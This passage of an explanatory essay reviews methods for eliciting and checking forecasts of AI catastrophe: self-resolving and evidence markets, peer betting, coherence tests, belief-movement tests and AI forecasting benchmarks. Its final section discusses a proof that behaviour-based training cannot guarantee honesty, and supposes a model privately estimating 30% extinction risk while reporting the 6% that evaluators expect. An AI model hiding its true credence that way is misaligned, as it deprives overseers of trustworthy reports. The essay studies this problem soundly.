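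The proof also leaves out money from outside the market. Someone could pay traders to report a particular number, though they would have to pay many traders because nobody knows who will be last. Traders can also manipulate ordinary markets, such as by driving up a price and selling before it falls, but those markets have a better defense because an actual outcome eventually rewards the traders who didn't go along with the manipulation.

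Organizers could keep some of that defense by settling bets on the real outcome if it becomes known, and on the final forecast only if it doesn't. Traders would then have to consider that their bets might be settled on what actually happened. This could help with a question about catastrophe, but it wouldn't reward people who correctly predict extinction.

A prediction market can also let arbiters decide how it settles. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) describes a market in which arbiters report what happened and traders bet on what the arbiters will say. An arbiter who also trades has a conflict of interest, so the market charges a trading fee and uses it to pay arbiters for honest reports. The arbiters still need to observe something, so the method suits vague claims, such as whether humans have lost control of a particular AI system, better than claims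 about extinction.

### Six people and ten urns

Before Srinivasan and colleagues published their design, *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) tested a simpler one that paid traders by the closing price. The test was meant to show whether such a market would become what John Maynard Keynes called a beauty contest, in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams predicted that it wouldn't, because traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed.

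Four students in England and two professionals in Australia took part in the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the researchers randomly assigned three people to a traditional market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the chance of drawing a black ball from the same urn. Participants saw sample draws at one-minute intervals, and the market closed at a random moment between one and two minutes after the fifth and last sample. The traditional market paid people for moving the price toward the true share of black balls, and the self-resolving market paid them for moving it toward the closing price.

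| | Traditional markets | Self-resolving markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, all ten rounds | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Average squared error without round 9 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Rounds with the more accurate final price | 6 | 4 |
| Final price in round 9 (truth: 28%) | 72% | 24% |
| Final price in round 1 (truth: 1%) | 22% | 23% |

The self-resolving markets had a much lower average error, but nearly all of the difference comes from round 9, when the traditional market was badly wrong. In the other nine rounds, the two kinds of market were about equally accurate. Final prices in the paired markets differed by about 14 percentage points on average. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that twenty markets were too few for a statistical test.

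When the researchers phoned the six participants two days later, four could clearly explain how the payments differed. One said they saw no option but to use the samples and assume that others were doing the same. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the price, to people in the self-resolving markets, as the market's judgment in light of everyone's samples.

*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reports a follow-up experiment in which self-resolving markets and markets settled by actual outcomes had practically equal average accuracy. Prices in the two kinds of market also followed more similar paths than prices in randomly paired markets.

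These results show that people don't necessarily stop trying to answer the question when nobody checks the answer. They are much less informative about extinction, because an urn gives everyone fresh, unbiased evidence and nobody cares how many black balls it contains. The 2018 experiment didn't test manipulation, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams worry that the slightest sign of it might destroy the convention of taking the question at face value. Round 1 also suggests that these markets may handle small probabilities badly, since both put a 1% chance above 20%, though traders who had seen only a few draws could hardly have told 1% from 10%.

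Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment on the later design, which uses random stopping and flat fees, and they call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Betting on the result of a survey

*Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) proposes a much simpler market for yes-or-no questions. Its asset is worth the share of people who answer "yes", and its price is the share everyone expected beforehand. People buy the asset by answering "yes" and sell it by answering "no". The later version, *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (2025), presents the same trades as bets.

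Suppose 30% of researchers said last year that the risk of extinction from AI was above 10%, so this year's price is 30 cents. If 36% say so this year, everyone who answers "yes" gains 6 cents and everyone who answers "no" loses 6 cents. As with the truth serum, people who treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think expect to earn more by answering honestly, even if they are in the minority.

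Participants must agree on the expected share of "yes" answers before they consult their own evidence, though their priors can differ. Last year's survey result is a natural choice unless a public event has changed expectations since. After a widely reported AI accident, even sceptics would expect more people to answer "yes" than last year and could profit by answering "yes" themselves.

In the experiment with boxes and marbles, paying for correct answers raised the share of people who did the extra work by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting raised it by nearly two-thirds as much. Baillon and colleagues also tried peer betting in a pandemic health survey, using the previous week's answers to set the price. More people admitted to breaking health guidelines than under a flat fee, which suggests that peer betting encourages people to give mildly embarrassing answers.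 This might be useful for surveying AI researchers who are reluctant to admit they are worried. But the method elicits only a yes or a no, so organizers would need several questions with different thresholds to estimate someone's credence.

### Paying for evidence as well as forecasts

A final forecast reveals little about why traders believe it, and sometimes it leaves out most of what they know. Suppose exactly one of three explanations for an AI model's strange behavior is correct, and all three start out equally likely. One expert has ruled out the first explanation and another has ruled out the second, so each gives the third a 50% chance. If they exchange only these numbers, they may assume that they have the same evidence and stay at 50%. Exchanging the evidence itself would show them that the third explanation is correct.

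Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, combine a play-money market with a public chat. When trading stops, a random draw settles the market as "true" with probability equal to the final price. If the price is 3%, tickets on the claim have a 3% chance of paying out. Someone with new evidence can buy tickets at the current price, post the evidence, and profit when other traders raise the price in response.

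Everyone starts with the same limited amount of play money, and the market can't close until trading has been quiet for some time, so a single person would struggle to distort the price. Osipov and Osipov argue that even if all the traders colluded, they would only be trading against the market's automated dealer, whose losses are limited. Their main argument assumes that people can prove what they post. An employee with a confidential test result might be unable to prove it without publishing the test, and the market would reward them for leaking it. The evidence for the proposal is theoretical, and the complete system has not been tried.

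Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, go further and let the submitted evidence settle the question. Traders can submit forecasts, evidence or both. The market closes when it has collected a set number of pieces, $K$. If $\theta_i$ is the share of the evidence that supports answer $i$, a random draw chooses that answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/\tau}}.$$

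The organizers choose $\tau$. A large value makes the draw less sensitive to the evidence, so traders gain less by withholding inconvenient evidence. They also earn money for evidence that improves the collection, even if they don't change the forecast.

Hossain and colleagues' main example is a market where people bet on which of several AI models is best at some task. The evidence is a set of test questions, which each model answers correctly or incorrectly. An AI judge rejects questions that are irrelevant, wrong or duplicated. Anyone who disagrees can stake money on an appeal, which they lose if the judge rejects the appeal.

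The rule makes much less sense for the probability of extinction. Suppose 30% of the evidence supports the claim that AI will cause extinction and 70% opposes it. The market settles on extinction 40% of the time with $\tau = 1$, 1.8% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$, and 0.03% of the time with $\tau = 0.05$. The same evidence produces very different prices depending on a number that the organizers choose for other reasons. With $\tau = 1$, the probability of settling on extinction can't fall below 27% even if every piece of evidence is against it. Counting pieces of evidence also lets ten weak arguments outweigh one decisive experiment.

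Hossain and colleagues recognize that a price in such a market is a forecast of how the market will settle, and suggest that organizers can analyze the collected evidence separately. For AI risk, this evidence might be the market's most useful product, since people could read it and form their own credences. So far the proposal has theorems but no experiment. Hossain and colleagues describe checking evidence in an adversarial market with real money as a substantial unsolved problem. Their model also assumes that evidence takes no money or effort to produce, whereas a good test of a dangerous AI system can take a team months.

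## Coherence tests and forecasts by AI systems

Peer prediction and self-resolving markets judge a forecast by what other people report. A coherence test needs only the forecaster's own answers, because some combinations of probabilities can't all be right. Researchers designed many of the newest tests for AI systems, which can answer thousands of related questions in a few hours. AI systems now also regularly estimate AI risk, which raises the problem of whether a system reports what it believes.

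### Credences that conflict

Extinction from AI can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, because extinction would also meet that threshold. The risk of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be higher than the risk by 2100, because a catastrophe that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Anyone can check a forecaster's answers against these rules as soon as the forecaster gives them.

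Forecasts on Metaculus once gave a 2% chance that humans would go extinct by 2100, but only a 1% chance that more than 95% of humans would be killed by then. Humans could in principle go extinct without being killed, if people stopped having children, but that can hardly account for a whole percentage point, because many people born in the 2020s should still be alive in 2100. Rounding is a better explanation, since 1.4% and 1.6% round to 1% and 2%. Different people may also have answered the two questions, so the crowd's forecasts could conflict even if no individual's did.

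If the same people answer both questions and each of them is coherent, the group's medians will be in the right order too. However, the medians may not add up to 100% even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people divide 100% among three possible causes of the next catastrophe. One answers 60%, 30% and 10%, another 10%, 60% and 30%, and the last 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for every cause is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%.

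### Measuring the conflict as a loss

If a bookmaker bought and sold tickets that pay $1 at the two Metaculus prices, a trader could buy a ticket on "more than 95% killed" for 1 cent and sell one on extinction for 2 cents. If AI killed everyone, the payouts would cancel, and if neither event happened, neither ticket would pay. The trader would keep the 1-cent difference in both cases, and would gain another dollar if AI killed 96% of people. The trader would receive that cent in advance, so keeping it wouldn't depend on anyone surviving to pay.

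At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, which would make every conflict look infinitely bad. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead imagine a market whose prices move as people trade, and which pays traders by the log score. They measure a conflict by the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. If one claim implies another but the forecaster gives the first a higher probability, $a$, than the second, $b$, this profit is

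$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right).$$

For the Metaculus pair, the profit is about 0.0017. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent only if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly what someone loses by giving a claim 50% and its opposite 60%. They allow smaller profits because a language model's answers vary a little when it is asked the same question again.

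The threshold is far too lenient for small probabilities. The Metaculus pair passes, even though extinction has twice the probability of the event it implies. Someone who put catastrophe at 0.1% could put extinction at 1.7%, seventeen times as high, and still pass. A coherence test for existential risk needs a much stricter threshold, or a rule that checks only which probability is larger.

### Changing your mind too often

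A person's credences can also conflict over time. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and is waiting for the results of a safety test. There is a one-in-four chance that the results will raise their credence to 25%, and otherwise it will fall to 5%. The weighted average of these is 10%, which matches their current credence, as it should.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a credence moves with how much uncertainty disappears. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and *uncertainty* as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current credence. In the example, the expected movement is

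$$0.25 \times 0.15^2 + 0.75 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0075.$$

Uncertainty starts at 0.09 and averages 0.0825 after the results, so it is also expected to fall by 0.0075. The two always match for someone who updates correctly, whatever the evidence. If a credence changes from $p$ to $p'$, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

The right-hand side averages zero because a coherent person can't expect their own credence to rise or fall.

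Because uncertainty can't fall below zero, someone who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of at most 0.09, however much they later learn. Each move from 5% to 15% or back adds 0.01, so nine such moves add up to 0.09. Someone who will die before the claim resolves should expect less than 0.09, because they will still be uncertain at the end.

The limit applies to the average, so someone can exceed it without making a mistake, for example by hearing alarming and reassuring news in turn. For a starting credence of 10%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a person who updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64. Seven swings between 10% and 60% would exceed that, but a commentator who switched between 5% and 15% every week would take more than three years to do so. The test can therefore detect wild swings in one person's record, but not ordinary fickleness.

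A single record also can't show that someone changed their forecast too little, because a person who says 10% for twenty years may be ignoring the evidence or may have seen nothing that should change their mind.

Pooling many records makes the test stronger. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a stable habit. Overreacting to news, forgetting what you believed before it, and choosing numbers carelessly all produce excess movement, but the carelessness would have to be extreme to explain the whole 20%.

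The same test would be hard to run on credences in extinction. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement across all records is at least 3. If people update correctly, reaching that total would take at least 34 records when they start at 10%, and about 800 when they start at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. The records should also be independent, which they would not be if 800 people revised the same credence in response to the same model release.

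The test doesn't work for predicted dates unless the forecaster also states how uncertain they are about the date. Otherwise, their expected year for artificial general intelligence could swing between 2030 and 2060 any number of times without breaking any rule.

### Coherent but wrong

Someone who is certain that nobody will build smarter-than-human AI this century can give every AI risk a probability near zero. Their credences will be in the right order and hardly move, so they will pass every test described so far. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test is also satisfied by a person who updates correctly from a mistaken picture of the world, or who never notices some of the evidence.

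Coherence tests also don't correct the bad incentives of outcome-based scoring. A forecaster who scores best by reporting zero risk of extinction can report zero for every version of the question and be coherent.

Failing a coherence test shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who sees a 40% chance that a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate will win by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

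The accuracy argument for coherence shows that such a repair always improves the total Brier score of the two forecasts, but the repair may not improve the forecast that a government cares about. For example, if someone's extinction estimate is higher than their catastrophe estimate, averaging the two could make the extinction estimate worse.

Calculating one probability from others can also hide an inconsistency. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated one of the four probabilities in each crux from the other three, so we can't tell whether participants would have given four consistent probabilities themselves.

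### Are consistent AI forecasters more accurate?

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested whether language models' forecasts were consistent with one another. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo often gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that didn't add up to 100%. The models also predicted sports records that got better and then worse, which a record can't do.

Paleka and colleagues then ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of models. They also measured the models' accuracy on two sets of resolved questions, one taken from forecasting platforms and one generated from news articles. The table shows four of the checks, with AI risk examples added. A high correlation means that the more consistent models also had better Brier scores.

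| Check | Example | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini, platform questions | Correlation with accuracy, platform questions | Correlation with accuracy, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | Catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| One event implies another | Extinction is no likelier than catastrophe | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | The chance of a pause, times the chance of catastrophe given a pause, equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
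| Averaging over a crux | Risk if METR finds self-copying models, and risk if it doesn't, average out to the overall risk | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlations are encouraging, but they come from a small number of models. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, so almost any test of ability would show some correlation with forecasting accuracy. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with accuracy on the same two sets. The checks that matter most for AI risk claims were also not the most informative. Ordering extinction and catastrophe correctly was only moderately related to accuracy, and following the averaging rule for cruxes was almost unrelated to it.

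Paleka and colleagues then made a model more consistent by adjusting its forecasts until a trader could no longer profit from them. The model improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Consistency may therefore help identify good forecasters even if making a model more consistent doesn't improve its accuracy. They also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the relationship between consistency and accuracy holds over several years.

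Later results differ on how consistent models have become. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models could handle nested and mutually exclusive events reliably. But Yuan and colleagues found large conflicts in the forecasts of GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, which they allowed to search the news. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For three or more outcomes whose probabilities should have added up to 100%, the typical error was about 47 points. Yuan and colleagues asked each question separately, so the model couldn't see its other answers. This may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results, since people also find it easier to be consistent when related questions are side by side.

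They then tried several ways to resolve the conflicts:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% |
| A trained model that reads the forecasts without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| The same method with the reasoning included | −9.3% |

Forcing the model's forecasts to be consistent barely improved their accuracy. Comparing the reasons behind them helped much more, probably because the model had found different evidence while researching different questions. When a panelist's credences conflict, organizers of human panels could likewise show the panelist both explanations and ask which credence to change.

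### Can AI systems forecast as well as people?

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) still ranked superforecasters ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

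Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the criticism is fair, and the institute acknowledges the problem.

However, a comparison with current human forecasters gives a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, though four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as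 the best people.

Forecasting well on market questions may not require much independent judgment. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. Staying close to the price is a good strategy for most events, but there is no reliable market price for extinction.

AI systems also seem to be weaker on the kinds of questions that matter most for AI risk. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems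 in mathematics, but AI went on to solve one.

The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can replay the game many times from the same point and change one decision, so they can observe what happens with and without a policy. These comparisons can show whether a system confuses correlation with causation, though its understanding of the game may not carry over to real governments.

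### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. The first forecasts came from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the most capable eligible models from four model families. Each week, each model does its own web search, then gives its probabilities, a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median.

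| | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These medians pass the simplest coherence tests. The risk never falls as the deadline moves further away, and an AI catastrophe is never more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. But they imply that the risk of an AI catastrophe in each of the three or so years after the first is about fourteen times the first year's risk. This is coherent, and there may be good reasons for it, but it is worth checking the explanations for them.

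For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models' forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 gave a lower forecast. Human experts on the institute's own panel gave a median of 2%.

AIRO also examines how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI model will have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. It then forecasts the risks again, assuming faster or slower progress than it predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their predictions, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. To be coherent, the forecasts must fall enough under slower progress to balance this rise. If the risk averaged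 1.42 times the overall forecast across the faster half of outcomes, it would have to average 0.58 times the overall forecast across the slower half. Because of confounding, a policymaker shouldn't read the factor of 1.42 as the effect of speeding up AI.

The institute's case for AIRO is partly that AI models can forecast many risks over many periods without fatigue, and can take account of new events within days. The institute also argues that the models' accuracy on ForecastBench is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. That accuracy is a reason to give them roughly the weight we would give superforecasters, but it leaves the level of risk largely unsettled. In 2022, superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, about a sixth of AIRO's figure. Some of the difference may reflect four years of AI progress, but it also shows that forecasters with similar short-range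 records can disagree greatly about 2100.

Agreement between the models is also weak evidence. All four come from OpenAI or Anthropic and were probably trained on much of the same text. They can also find the same expert surveys online, so their answers may partly repeat what people have already said.

Nobody has tested AI models on forecasts of events that kill 10% of humanity. AIRO includes smaller disasters, such as cyber incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Forecasts of these can resolve within a few years, but the disasters are also rare, so it could take a long time to learn whether the models overestimate their probability.

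The weekly forecasts will at least make the belief-movement test possible. A credence that starts at 6% has an initial uncertainty of 0.056. If the forecast for 2050 started there and changed by two percentage points every week, its movement would exceed 0.056 in under three years. Analysts would need to follow each model separately, because the median can also change when the institute replaces a model in the group.

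### Does an AI system report what it believes?

Even a knowledgeable model is useful only if its forecasts reflect what it knows. Developers can reward a model for correct answers about things they can check and hope that it will be equally honest about everything else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that such honesty can't be guaranteed. *Latent* here means hidden from the people asking.

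In their example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about the weather. The system and the developers both see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody measures sunshine. Training might produce a system that gives its own best guess about the sunshine, or one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be correct. The two systems give the same answers to every question the developers can check, so they earn the same rewards.

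Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method can guarantee an honest system if the method depends only on how the system behaves. This holds even if the developers never make a mistake in their feedback.

No one knows whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. A model trained on thousands of resolved forecasting questions might report its own credence in extinction, or it might report a number that human evaluators would find reasonable. Suppose evaluators would find 6% reasonable, while the model's own estimate is 30%. Its record on resolved questions would not show which of the two it was reporting. Coherence tests might not show this either, since a model that imitates a sensible evaluator can give perfectly consistent answers. If the model reported 6%, its forecast would resemble one produced by reciprocal scoring, in that it would be a good prediction of what other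 people think.

The theorem rules out certainty about a model's honesty only for methods that judge the model by its behavior. It doesn't show that current models are dishonest, or even that dishonesty is likely. Researchers might do better by examining a model's internal workings to find out what it believes. They could test such a method on beliefs whose content they already know, but they would still have to assume that it works as well for the model's credence in extinction.
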